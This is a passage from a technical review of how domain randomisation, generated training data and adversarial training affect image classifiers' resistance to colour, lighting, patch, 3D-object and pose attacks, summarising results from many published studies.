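| ViT-B | Photographs | 76.78% | 20.45% | 26.64% |
| ViT-B | Generated from class names | 50.96% | 5.06% | 9.92% |
| CLIP | Photographs | 68.27% | 6.31% | 9.24% |
| CLIP | Generated | 55.11% | 2.02% | 3.67% |

The ResNet-50 trained on generated images classified far fewer clean images correctly than the one trained on photographs. This does not fully explain its lower accuracy under attack, because it also kept one-seventh as large a share of its correct answers.

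The share of correct answers kept under attack still counts all correct answers equally. Suppose one network gives the right class a probability of 45% and the next class 40%, while another gives them 95% and 2%. Both are correct, but a much smaller change to the image may be enough to fool the first. A network that does poorly on photographs is probably correct by a narrow margin more often, and dividing by clean accuracy does not correct for that.

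The comparison also mixes the effect of varied backgrounds with that of replacing photographs with generated images. Diffusion models can leave faint artefacts in the fine detail of their images, which also lack the noise and blur of real cameras. On damaged photographs, the ResNet-50 trained on generated images kept 33.50% of its clean accuracy, compared with 66.10% for the one trained on photographs. The training recipes may have differed too. The photograph-trained ResNet-50 is about four points more accurate than the ordinary one in Gavrikov and Keuper's tests. In those tests, a better recipe alone more than doubled robust accuracy.

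Another experiment suggests that the lack of photographs is the main problem. Singh and colleagues compared CLIP networks, each trained on 371 million images. Under FGSM, the network trained on photographs kept 12% of its accuracy, the one trained on generated images kept 4%, and the one trained on a mixture kept 12%. Replacing some of the photographs with generated images therefore made the network neither easier nor harder to attack.

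The best evidence on variety comes from ViT-B networks trained only on generated images, because it avoids the comparison with photographs. Each network's training set contained 16 million images made from one type of prompt: the class name alone, the class name with a caption describing a scene, or the class name after one of 80 templates such as "high-quality photo of".

| Prompts | Accuracy without attack | Share kept under FGSM | Share kept on damaged photographs | Shape bias |
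|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class names | 51% | 17% | 42% | 56% |
| Captions | 60% | 17% | 44% | 45% |
| Templates | 55% | 18% | 54% | 69% |

Singh and colleagues attribute the benefits of captions and templates to the greater variety of images they produce. Templates clearly helped with damaged photographs, but neither templates nor captions made much difference to resistance to FGSM. This matches the results for Stylized-ImageNet, where varied styles improved resistance to noise and blur far more than resistance to attack. But FGSM is a weak attack, and Singh and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with PGD.

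Generated images are more useful when combined with adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that they make adversarially trained networks more robust on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, especially when the classifier is also trained to make its internal features resemble those of a diffusion model. The generated images provide more examples to attack during training.

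### Choosing the hardest scenes

Ordinary domain randomisation spends much of its time on scenes that the network already handles well. Khirodkar, Yoo and Kitani (2018), in *VADRA*, proposed adversarial domain randomisation, in which a second program, called the policy, learns to choose the rendering settings that are hardest for the network. With D for the distribution from which the policy draws its settings s, the objective is

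minimise over θ: the largest, over D, of [ the average, over s drawn from D, of L(θ; image of s, label of s) ]

Training alternates between the two programs. The renderer makes a batch of scenes from the policy's current distribution, and the network trains on them. The renderer then makes another batch, and the policy shifts towards the settings that caused the most errors. If the policy could use any distribution, it would cause the most errors by always selecting the single worst setting. The method would then amount to adversarial training that changes scenes instead of pixels.

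Khirodkar and colleagues tested this on four tasks:

- For naming the colours of rendered shapes, the policy controlled 252 combinations of shape, material, colour and size. It learned to favour small objects, which were the hardest, and the network improved faster than with uniform random draws.
- For recognising 12 types of object in photographs, the policy controlled only which type to render. It favoured pairs that the network confused, such as cars and buses. Mean accuracy rose from 25.5% to 27.1%, or from 47.6% to 50.5% when training also used unlabelled photographs.
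- For finding cars in surveillance footage, the policy controlled what to place in the scene and where. With 5,000 training images, the detection score for one camera rose from 88.1 to 94.7. With 10,000 images, uniform random draws did slightly better, at 97.6 compared with 96.4.
- For estimating depth in the same footage, the policy put more objects far from the camera. Khirodkar and colleagues showed example results but gave no scores.

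The car results suggest that the method mainly helps by getting more from a small number of images. With enough random draws, ordinary domain randomisation also covered the difficult scenes.

None of these tests included an attack, and hard scenes are very different from adversarial examples. In the test with 12 types of object, the policy could make buses more common in the training data, but it could not alter a particular picture of a bus. Even a policy that controlled every lamp and texture would be limited to images the renderer can produce, so a network can train on the hardest scenes without being exposed to anything like a pixel attack.

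Attacks through a renderer also tend to be weaker than attacks on pixels. *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* (2017) found that changing the physical settings of a scene fooled networks less often than changing pixels, and that the changes had to be much larger to succeed. Training on the worst scenes therefore addresses a more limited attacker than one who can change pixels directly.

Other methods also train on changes chosen to be difficult. *DeceptionNet* (2019) uses a second network to choose harmful changes to synthetic images. The paper argues that "blind" domain randomisation cannot address some weaknesses specific to a network's design, which pixel attacks seem to expose. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) searches for the camera angles that cause the most errors and trains on images rendered from them. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*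 (2018) compares training on random lighting with training on lighting optimised to fool the network.

### Radar images and adversarial training

A series of studies on military radar combines randomised simulation with adversarial training against small calculated changes. The networks identify vehicles in images from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from radio pulses sent by a moving aircraft or satellite. Because real labelled examples are scarce, Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux trained only on simulated images in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022). They tested on MSTAR, a public set of real radar images of ten types of vehicle. Later papers call their method ADASCA.

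In every epoch, the software randomises physical properties of each radar image: its resolution, background brightness and texture, sensor noise and vehicle position. It also deletes a random half of the vehicle's brightest points. The ranges for the background are wide because engineers cannot know it in advance. Adversarial training then adds an FGSM change of limited L2 size to each image. This step is meant to make the network work better on real radar images, not to stop an attacker.

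Camus and colleagues measured what each part contributed:

| Training | Accuracy on real radar images |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with random shifts | 25.53% to 43.06% |
| With domain randomisation added | 50.48% |
| With adversarial training added | 66.70% |
| With a larger network (DenseNet121) | 73.36% |
| With averaging over ten networks and 20 shifted copies | 75.34% |

The first row is a range because, without randomisation, the engineers had to choose one background level. Domain randomisation added 24.95 points over the worst choice and 7.42 over the best. Adversarial training added another 16.22. In a separate test of earlier methods, adding adversarial training to random shifts raised accuracy from 43.06% to 54.48%. Adding random noise and dropout, which switches off random units in the network, lowered it to 30.01%. The calculated changes used in adversarial training can therefore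 help a network trained on simulated images work on real ones even when random noise does not, although this test did not separate the effects of noise and dropout.

All these figures are for real images without an attack, as are those in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025). That paper used training images from two simulators that make different simplifications. Accuracy on MSTAR was 80.58% with one simulator, 86.35% with the other and 87.91% with both.

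*Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) includes a test on attacked images. The team simulated nine kinds of ground, from smooth tarmac to very rough terrain, because radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground beneath it. Averaging the predictions of five networks trained on all nine gave 87% accuracy on MSTAR. The team then ran adversarial attacks on new simulated test images to imitate the difference between simulated and real radar. Average accuracy was 93.59%.

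That figure is not a useful measure of robust accuracy, because the paper gives no attack budget and tests no network without adversarial training. The attacked images were also easier for the networks than the real, unattacked ones, so the attack may have been mild. The test does show the value of varying the ground. Networks trained on one kind of ground averaged 93.02% on attacked images with that ground, but about 3.7 points less on images with other kinds.

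## Attacks that change colour or lighting

Domain randomisation most often varies colour and lighting, so it is most likely to protect a classifier against attacks limited to these properties. The few direct tests are encouraging. A network trained on random colour shifts kept 69.1% accuracy against an attacker who tried up to 1,000 such shifts on each image, while an ordinary network kept 5.7%. But most designers of colour attacks have tested them only on ordinary networks and on networks adversarially trained against pixel changes, so it is largely unknown how well training on random colours protects against other colour attacks.

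A classifier's resistance to these attacks depends largely on whether training included the attacker's change. Suppose training rotates the hue of each whole image by up to 30 degrees in either direction around the colour wheel. An attack that rotates the whole image's hue by 20 degrees is within the sampled range, and one that rotates it by 90 degrees is outside it. An attack that rotates only the sky's hue by 20 degrees is small, but training never sampled changes to just part of an image.

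### Shifting hue and saturation

The simplest colour attack controls two numbers. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, described each pixel by its hue (its position on the colour wheel, from 0 to 1), its saturation (how vivid it is) and its value (the largest of its red, green and blue levels). They then changed the hue and saturation of all pixels by the same amounts:

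new hue = (hue + δₕ) mod 1

new saturation = saturation + δₛ, kept between 0 and 1

The "mod 1" makes the hue wrap around the wheel. A shift of 0.5 takes blue, at 0.67, to 0.17, which is yellow. The attack tries up to 1,000 random pairs of shifts and stops at the first pair that fools the network. It starts with no change in saturation and gradually allows larger changes, which favours more natural-looking images.

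| Network, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under colour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Adversarially trained on pixel changes | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16 trained on random colour shifts | 89.9% | 69.1% |

A single random hue shift fooled the ordinary network on more than 14% of images. Adversarial training against pixel changes barely helped, but training with random colour changes preserved about three-quarters of the network's correct answers. This colour training reduced accuracy on unaltered images by less than four percentage points.

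This is a clear test of an attack inside the sampled range, because the training shifts covered every hue and the full range of saturation. The search was also fairly thorough. If 0.5% of the possible shifts fooled the network on some image, 1,000 evenly spread draws would find at least one of them more than 99% of the time. The 69.1% is therefore probably close to the accuracy under the worst possible shift, although the attack tries few large changes in saturation. Sehwag and colleagues found a smaller gain, about 22 points, against random searches over brightness and contrast, but those attacks did less damage to begin with.

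Hue shifts also change how light or dark parts of a picture look. Pure blue (0, 0, 255) and pure yellow (255, 255, 0) have the same "value", but a standard greyscale conversion turns the blue into 29 and the yellow into 226. The trained network had therefore learned to cope with some reversals of light and dark as well as new colours. Hosseini and Poovendran still expected it to be vulnerable to other kinds of change, which they did not test.

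### Recolouring regions and changing palettes

A strong hue shift can turn a person's face green, which looks obviously wrong. *ColorFool* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) avoids this by using a second network to find the people, plants, sky and water in an image. The attack leaves people unchanged, shifts the colours of plants, sky and water within natural-looking ranges, and can shift everything else by any amount. Lightness stays fixed and each shift has two components, so the attacker controls at most eight numbers. Like the hue attack, it tries random shifts that gradually get stronger.

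ColorFool fooled a ResNet-50 on 91.7% of ImageNet photographs and 97.5% of CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-10, its designers also tested it against a ResNet-110 defended by adversarial training and a modified loss. These defences cut the success rate of a many-step pixel attack from 96.9% to 50.0%, but ColorFool still succeeded on 99.9% of images.

Whether the randomised training data covers this attack depends on how engineers randomise colour. Ordinary colour augmentation shifts the colours of a whole photograph together, so it never changes the sky separately from a car beneath it. A simulator that gives each object its own random texture, as Tobin and colleagues' did, recolours objects independently. Training in such a simulator might therefore protect against region-based attacks better than ordinary colour augmentation, but Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues did not test networks trained in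 either way.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, also divided the image into regions, but only to choose a realistic palette. For each kind of object or surface, the attack picks one of 20 sets of colours taken from real photographs. It combines these sets according to the area each region covers, then moves the whole image towards the combined palette:

new colour = T · (old colour − μ) + μₚ

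Here μ is the image's average colour, μₚ is the palette's average colour, and T is a 3 by 3 matrix that mixes the three colour components. The nine numbers in T and three in μₚ describe the whole change. The attack compares 50 random palettes, improves the best one's matrix with 15 gradient steps, and repeats this process ten times. Without the gradient steps and repeats, the success rate against an Inception-v3 network fell from 83.8% to 51.6%.

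This attack applies the same formula to every pixel, so it does not recolour regions independently. The change closely resembles that made by the narrowest of Xu and colleagues' random filters, which mixes each pixel's red, green and blue values with random weights. Yuan and colleagues did not test a network trained with those filters, though it would be a natural target. They did test an adversarially trained ResNeXt, which misclassified 60.1% of the attack images generated using Inception-v3, compared with 19.8% of the originals.

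### One colour map for every pixel

*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) introduced ReColorAdv, which gives the attacker far more control. It maps each colour in an image to a new one, so pixels that share a colour must change in the same way. The map works in a colour space where colours the same distance apart look about equally different to people. The attacker uses PGD to choose new colours at 16 × 32 × 32 grid points, and the map interpolates between them. Each of the 16,384 points has three numbers, so the attacker adjusts 49,152 numbers in total.

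That is more than the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, but the map limits how far any colour may move, and a penalty discourages the attacker from moving similar colours in different directions. In a version that uses red, green and blue values, the limit is about 25/255, roughly three times the usual limit on pixel changes.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness. The network trained with it had a different design from the others.

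| Training | No attack | ReColorAdv | Pixel attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, using ReColorAdv | 88.7% | 45.8% | 5.7% |
| Adversarial, using pixel changes | 84.8% | 50.6% | 30.6% |
| TRADES, using pixel changes | 84.4% | 59.2% | 53.6% |

Training against pixel changes protected networks from ReColorAdv at least as well as training against ReColorAdv itself. Similarly, in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), a network adversarially trained with an L-infinity budget kept 67.8% accuracy under ReColorAdv, and one trained with an L2 budget kept 33.9%. Neither was robust in general. The L-infinity network classified only 13.2% of images correctly under every one of the study's 12 attacks.

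The size of the colour changes probably explains why pixel training helps against ReColorAdv but fails against hue shifts and ColorFool. ReColorAdv moves each colour a short distance, not far beyond what pixel training covers, whereas a hue shift can move a colour value from 0 to 255.

The protection was weaker in the other direction. A network adversarially trained with ReColorAdv was only 5.7% accurate against pixel attacks. If training on calculated colour changes leaves a network this vulnerable, training on random ones is unlikely to stop pixel attacks.

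### Steering a colourisation network

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) introduces cAdv, an attack built on a network that colours black-and-white photographs. A user can guide this network with colour hints and a mask that marks where the hints apply. The attack keeps only an image's lightness, then uses gradients to adjust the hints and mask until the recoloured image fools the classifier. The attacker controls two colour values and one mask value per pixel, as many numbers as in a pixel attack, but the network tends to produce smooth colours that follow the outlines of objects.

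To keep the results realistic, the attack starts with 50 of the image's true colours, taken from areas where the colourisation network's predictions are most certain, such as a road, which is nearly always grey. With Bhattad and colleagues' preferred settings, the attack made a ResNet-50 output the attacker's chosen wrong class for 99.83% of images. The same images produced that class on 14.13% of attempts against an ordinary ResNet-152 and 12.5% against an adversarially trained one, so adversarial training made little difference.

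Yuan and colleagues compared all these attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. They made the altered images using a ResNet-18 and also tested them on a ResNet-50.

| Attack | Numbers the attacker controls | Errors by ResNet-18 | Errors by ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.1% | 7.5% |
| Hue and saturation | 2 | 93.4% | 37.0% |
| ColorFool | Up to 8 | 93.0% | 22.9% |
| Natural Color Fool | 12 | 92.9% | 66.7% |
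| ReColorAdv | 49,152 | 98.6% | 38.1% |
| cAdv | 3 per pixel | 100.0% | 41.2% |

An attacker who will accept any wrong answer needs to control very few numbers. The two-number attack fooled ResNet-18 almost as often as attacks that use thousands. More control matters when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. Bhattad and colleagues tried the hue and saturation attack for this purpose on ImageNet, and it succeeded only 1.2% of the time.

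This favours random colour training, since a defender can thoroughly cover the possible values of two numbers. But no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used the more flexible methods to attack a network trained on random colours, and the older papers did not either.

User studies differ on how natural these images look. In Bhattad and colleagues' own study, people who saw an original beside its recoloured version picked the recoloured one as real 47.3% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) reports a study with 346 participants, designed to meet stricter statistical standards than earlier ones. None of the three colour attacks and three diffusion-based attacks tested produced changes that people reliably failed to notice. Someone checking the images could therefore spot such changes, but a classifier used without human checks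 can still mistake a visibly recoloured car for something else.

### Removing colour altogether

A network that sees only greyscale images cannot react to changes that do not alter grey levels. Greyscale conversion therefore shows the most that training a network to ignore such changes could achieve.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (Aydin, Sen and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that shifts the colour information at each pixel a short distance across the image while keeping the brightness fixed. On CIFAR-10, it fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 98.1% of images and one adversarially trained with PGD on 67%. Converting images to greyscale should completely defeat this attack because it removes the colour information, but it lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 93.7% to 86.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.6% to 79.5% on a set of larger photographs.

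Greyscale conversion also helped against Natural Color Fool when the attacker used a different network to make the images. A VGG-19 network misclassified 57.7% of the attacked images in colour and 37.9% in greyscale. However, greyscale conversion raised the network's error rate on unattacked images from 11.4% to 26.7%, so it would be a poor choice unless attacks were common.

White-box attackers can get around this defence by changing lightness too. When Laidlaw and Feizi trained a network on greyscale images, the ReColorAdv attack cut its accuracy from 88.3% to 4.1%, almost as low as the 3.0% for the colour network. Domain randomisation would therefore also need to vary lightness in the ways an attacker can.

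### Colours beyond the training range

Training with random hues can cover the whole colour wheel, so an attacker can't choose a hue outside the training range. Engineers usually choose narrower ranges for other settings, such as those used for colour jitter, which barely helped in Lee and colleagues' test on images of dogs and cats.

The closest recent evidence comes from Zimmerli and colleagues, who overlaid coloured shapes on photographs and found that training on some colours did not extend protection to new ones. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on patterns in one colour scheme raised its accuracy from 26.17% to 87.16% under patterns at about half opacity. Another network, trained on two colour schemes, resisted both better, but a third scheme still lowered its performance. These results may not apply exactly to the other attacks, because the patterns add shapes to a photograph instead of recolouring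 what is already there.

### Lighting as a set of coefficients

Lighting is harder to describe than a hue shift because light reaches an object from every direction. In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu and colleagues used spherical harmonics, a fixed set of smooth patterns on a sphere. The first pattern is equally bright in all directions, the next three vary from one side to the other, and later ones contain finer detail. Adding the patterns together in different amounts approximates almost any distant lighting:

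light from direction ω ≈ U₁ · Y₁(ω) + U₂ · Y₂(ω) + … + U₄₉ · Y₄₉(ω)

Each Y is a pattern, and the matching coefficient U sets its strength. With separate coefficients for red, green and blue, the attacker controls 147 numbers. The first few patterns account for about 99% of the appearance of a matte object, so the later ones mostly make small adjustments.

The renderer assumes matte surfaces, distant lights and no cast shadows. Under these assumptions, each pixel's brightness is a weighted sum of the coefficients, so the software can calculate exactly how the pixel changes when a coefficient does. It combines this with the classifier's gradient:

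effect of Uᵢ on the loss = the sum, over all pixels, of (effect of the pixel on the loss) × (effect of Uᵢ on the pixel)

The attacker then changes all the coefficients slightly in the direction that makes the classifier less likely to choose the right class, renders the object again and repeats. An attack usually takes fewer than ten steps. One such change in lighting made a classifier label a T-shirt as a miniskirt.

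Liu and colleagues found that lighting attacks which had fooled a ResNet also fooled AlexNet 81.2% of the time and DenseNet 43.5% of the time. Lighting optimised for five camera views also worked on 64.2% of views that the attack had not used, compared with 29.4% for lighting optimised for one view. The team could still find damaging settings, but with more difficulty, when it limited the attacker to realistic daylight, described by only three numbers for the sun's position and the haziness of the sky.

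### Training on random and adversarial lighting

The same team tested whether training on rendered lighting helps with real photographs. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and added 100 rendered images of oranges to some of the training sets. For random lighting, they changed the lighting coefficients by random amounts of up to 0.5 in each epoch. For adversarial lighting, they recalculated the most damaging coefficients in each epoch, in up to 30 steps.

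They then photographed real oranges 500 times while a projector cast different patterns of light on them:

| Images added to CIFAR-100 | Accuracy on photographs of oranges |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Rendered oranges, random lighting | 40.4% |
| Rendered oranges, adversarial lighting | 65.8% |

Each figure is an average over five networks. All three kinds of network scored about 77% on the ordinary CIFAR-100 test, so the gains came with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Training with random lighting helped a great deal, and training with adversarial lighting helped more. Similarly, in Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet test, training on the worst of ten versions beat training on one random version.

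The experiment has several weaknesses as a test of domain randomisation. The ordinary networks were trained without rendered oranges, so some of the first gain may come from the extra pictures rather than the varied lighting. A network that had become more likely to label any image "orange" would also score better, because the test contained no other objects. The two lighting methods may have covered different ranges, since the adversarial search could take some coefficients beyond the 0.5 limit used for random lighting.

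The team also did not design the projected patterns to fool the networks, so the patterns were not an attack. A more direct test would optimise the lighting against a network trained on random lighting, first within the 0.5 limit and then beyond it. Accuracy would probably be lower than on these photographs, because an attacker would choose the worst lighting for each image.

### Shadows on traffic signs

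Attackers can also manipulate light in the physical world. *Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022) presents an attack that uses shadows to fool traffic sign recognition systems. A shadow across part of a sign darkens only that part and creates a new edge where the shadow ends.

Random brightness changes to whole images would not produce a shadow's edge on a sign, because they darken every part of the sign together. The random lighting in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* would not produce one either, because it leaves out cast shadows. Neither method samples such shadows, even if its training images include signs that are just as dark. To include them, engineers would need a simulator that renders cast shadows and places random objects between the light and the sign.

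## Attacks with patches, printed objects and unusual poses

An attacker can also add a sticker to a scene, repaint an object or turn it to an odd angle, and these attacks can work in ordinary light. Training on randomly sampled poses gives real protection against odd angles, because only six numbers describe an object's position and rotation. Adding random stickers to the training images gives almost no protection against a sticker that an attacker has optimised. Attackers also randomise the viewpoint and lighting while designing an object, so that it fools classifiers under most conditions.

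### A sticker that works in any scene

An adversarial patch covers a small area of an image, and the attacker can set its pixels to any values. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed one that makes classifiers label images "toaster". At each step, they pasted the patch into different photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, then adjusted its pixels to make "toaster" more likely on average. This is expectation over transformation, with the photograph varying as well. The finished patch doesn't depend on the scene, so anyone can print a copy and use it.

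Brown and colleagues tested patches on five ImageNet networks, using 400 photographs for each patch size. The optimised patches fooled the networks far more often than a picture of a real toaster did, even when the tested network had not been used to design them. In a physical demonstration, a VGG16 network classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed patch on the table, it classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patch was less effective against a phone app that had not been used to design it, and worked only when it filled a large part of the picture.

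Brown and colleagues suggest that patches work because they are more conspicuous to a classifier than any real object. A training photograph may show several objects but has only one label, so the classifier learns to pick out the most conspicuous one.

### Training on random patches

In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) tested whether random patches protect a network in the way that random stray objects helped Tobin and colleagues' network cope with clutter. They used CIFAR-10 images and patches of 8 by 8 pixels, about 6% of the image, which they kept away from the centre to avoid hiding the object.

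Rao and colleagues trained one network on random patches and two on patches optimised from scratch against the network as it trained. They then attacked each network with patches optimised for each test image, starting from three random positions. The table shows accuracies calculated from their error rates.

| Patches used in training | No attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
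| None | 90.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Random | 90.9% | 45.3% | 6.2% | 2.5% |
| Optimised, fixed position | 89.9% | 68.8% | 56.7% | 26.1% |
| Optimised, random position | 90.9% | 83.6% | 81.9% | 42.8% |

Training on random patches seemed to help against a ten-step attack, but almost all of the benefit disappeared when the attacker took more steps. As with random noise over a whole image, the random draws rarely came close to the most damaging patterns, even though an 8 by 8 patch has only 192 colour values. When the contents were optimised, however, random positions raised accuracy under the longest attack from 26.1% to 42.8%. A patch has only a few hundred possible positions in such a small image, so random draws cover them well.

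Adversarial training on patches also avoided the usual loss of accuracy on clean images. But the 42.8% accuracy may be an overestimate, because accuracy was still falling as the attack ran longer.

### Ready-made patches against augmented networks

In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) made a broader comparison using ten ready-made patches. Each patch is 50 by 50 pixels, covers about 5% of a standard ImageNet input, and is designed to make a classifier predict a particular class, such as "banana" or "electric guitar". They optimised the patches on three older networks together, with random rotations and shifts, and pasted them into 5,000 photographs. They tested 127 networks and gave detailed results for 15, including a group of three that they classed as augmented.

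One of the three comes from the DeepAugment team, and another comes from Engstrom and colleagues' work on rotations and shifts. The third's design makes it less sensitive to shifts, so it isn't really a test of random training.

| Networks | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patches | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three used to make the patches | 56.2–69.7% | 9.4–28.9% | 16–41% |
| Three with ordinary training | 69.6–73.7% | 41.2–54.1% | 59–73% |
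| Augmented, DeepAugment team | 76.9% | 63.2% | 82% |
| Augmented, rotations and shifts | 68.4% | 49.5% | 72% |
| Augmented, shift-resistant design | 56.6% | 19.1% | 34% |
| Three adversarially trained on pixel changes | 53.5–64.1% | 38.5–49.5% | 72–79% |
| Three trained on many more images | 73.5–83.8% | 50.7–77.4% | 69–92% |

Pintor and colleagues conclude that augmentation does not generally improve resistance to patches. That conclusion depends heavily on the poor result for the shift-resistant network, which may be a modified AlexNet, since its accuracy without patches is almost the same as AlexNet's 56.2%. If so, that would explain why the patches worked so well on it, because AlexNet was one of the three networks used to make them. The other two augmented networks roughly matched or beat the best ordinary network, but augmentation may not be the reason, because the networks also differ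 in design.

These are also transfer attacks, except on the first three networks. An attacker who optimised a patch against one of the augmented networks would probably do much more damage. Augmentation may therefore help slightly against ready-made patches, but Rao and colleagues' experiment shows that random patches help little against an attacker with full access.

A model that can classify images with missing parts does not necessarily resist adversarial patches. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) blacked out a random half of each ImageNet photograph. A small vision transformer classified 70% of the images correctly, compared with 0.1% for a ResNet-50. But the paper also reports that training transformers to focus on shape, using Stylized-ImageNet, left them vulnerable to adversarial attacks and common image damage.

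### The turtle that a classifier called a rifle

Flat stickers and solid objects look different from different angles, so an attack designed for one view may fail from another. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this problem by changing an object's surface pattern but not its shape. They designed a turtle that Inception-v3 would label "rifle", a class they chose at random.

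Ordinary adversarial examples often stop working when the camera moves or the light changes. Athalye and colleagues therefore randomised these conditions while optimising the pattern. They drew the settings from these ranges, with pixel values running from 0 to 1:

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Rotation of the object | Any |
| Camera distance | 2.5 to 3.0 units |
| Background | Solid colours, 0.1 to 1.0 in each channel |
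| Overall brightness | Multiplied by 0.5 to 2.0, then shifted by up to 0.15 |
| Each colour channel | Multiplied by 0.7 to 1.3, then shifted by up to 0.15 |
| Camera noise | Standard deviation of up to 0.1 |

Tobin and colleagues randomised much the same things to transfer a network from a simulator to the real world as Athalye and colleagues did to transfer an attack. The attack's colour ranges also allowed for the 3D printer's poor colour reproduction.

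For any one pose and set of conditions, their renderer calculates each pixel as a weighted sum of values in the surface pattern:

rendered image = M · pattern + b

M specifies which part of the pattern appears at each pixel, and b covers everything else, such as the background. The attacker can therefore follow the gradient back through the renderer, as in the lighting attacks. Each step averaged the results over 40 renderings, at least eight of them in new poses. A penalty on visible colour changes kept the object recognisable.

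In simulation, they made 200 patterns by pairing each of ten objects with 20 target classes. The classifier gave the attacker's chosen class in 83.4% of random views and the correct one in only 1.1%. They then printed two of the objects and photographed each 100 times from many angles:

| Printed object | Attacker's class | Another wrong class | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, aimed at "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
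| Baseball, aimed at "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time. Many of the other wrong answers were close to the target, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle.

An attack that works under a wider range of conditions generally requires a more visible change to the pattern, and it is not guaranteed to work outside the ranges the attacker chose. But ordinary changes in light and viewpoint offer little protection if the attacker has already randomised them.

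Athalye and colleagues attacked only an ordinary network. A defender could train a network on turtles with random surface patterns, as Tobin and colleagues did with other objects, which might make it rely more on shape. Rao and colleagues' results with patches suggest that training on random patterns would still leave the network vulnerable to optimised ones, though nobody seems to have tested this on a printed object.

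### Familiar objects in strange poses

Some attacks don't alter an object's surface. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) changed only the position and rotation of 3D models of 30 familiar objects, mostly vehicles. Inception-v3 classified 83.23% of rendered images correctly when the objects appeared in common views. In random poses, its median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%.

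That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the random poses include objects very close to the camera or far from it, and a person might not recognise all of them either. Still, the classifier often failed after small changes from a pose it had classified correctly. The smallest change the team found that caused an error was typically a tilt of about 8 degrees, a sideways shift of 2 pixels or a 5.4% change in apparent size.

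Lighting made little difference. For the typical object, accuracy was low in bright, medium and dark scenes, and varied by at most 2.29 percentage points between them.

An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer can search for a pose that produces it. Alcorn and colleagues chose 50 common wrong answers for each object and tried to produce each one. Random search succeeded in 78% of attempts. Estimating the gradient by moving the object slightly each way succeeded in 92%, but calculating the gradient through a differentiable renderer succeeded in only 32%.

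Poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence also fooled AlexNet 99.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of transfer, because AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses. The same poses fooled YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs, 75.5% of the time, which is better evidence that networks share this weakness.

### Training on sampled poses

Alcorn and colleagues also trained AlexNet on adversarial poses of the 30 objects. Its error rate on random poses fell from 99.67% to 6.7% for those objects, but only from 99.81% to 89.2% for seven new objects from the same classes. The network had learned to recognise the original objects from many angles, but not others of the same kind.

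A larger set of objects gives better results. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* describes an experiment with 1,000 objects from 100 classes, using 90% of the objects for training. The attacker adjusts the camera's three rotation angles and three position coordinates to search for several regions of viewpoints that cause errors at once. The table shows accuracy on the remaining objects from viewpoints selected by this search.

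| Views added to training photographs | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 29.1% |
| Common views | 19.3% | 46.5% |
| Random views | 33.5% | 67.3% |
| Damaging views found by search | 59.6% | 83.1% |

Random views gave ResNet-50 about half the improvement that searched views did, and gave the transformer about 70%. Neither method noticeably changed accuracy on ordinary photographs. A wider randomised distribution can therefore cover much of the range of poses an attack might use, if it includes many objects as well as many angles. However, the experiment used a narrower range of camera positions than Alcorn and colleagues did, which makes the poses easier to cover.

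General-purpose augmentation does not replace training on varied viewpoints. Networks trained with AugMix or DeepAugment, and networks adversarially trained on pixel changes, did poorly on a separate set of nearly 100,000 images taken from viewpoints that mislead classifiers.

The benefit was much smaller on ordinary video. Training ResNet-50 on views found by search raised its accuracy from 81.4% to 86.9% on cameras, but only from 38.8% to 39.8% on chairs. No attacker chose the unusual views in these videos, so the small gains don't contradict the larger gains under attack.

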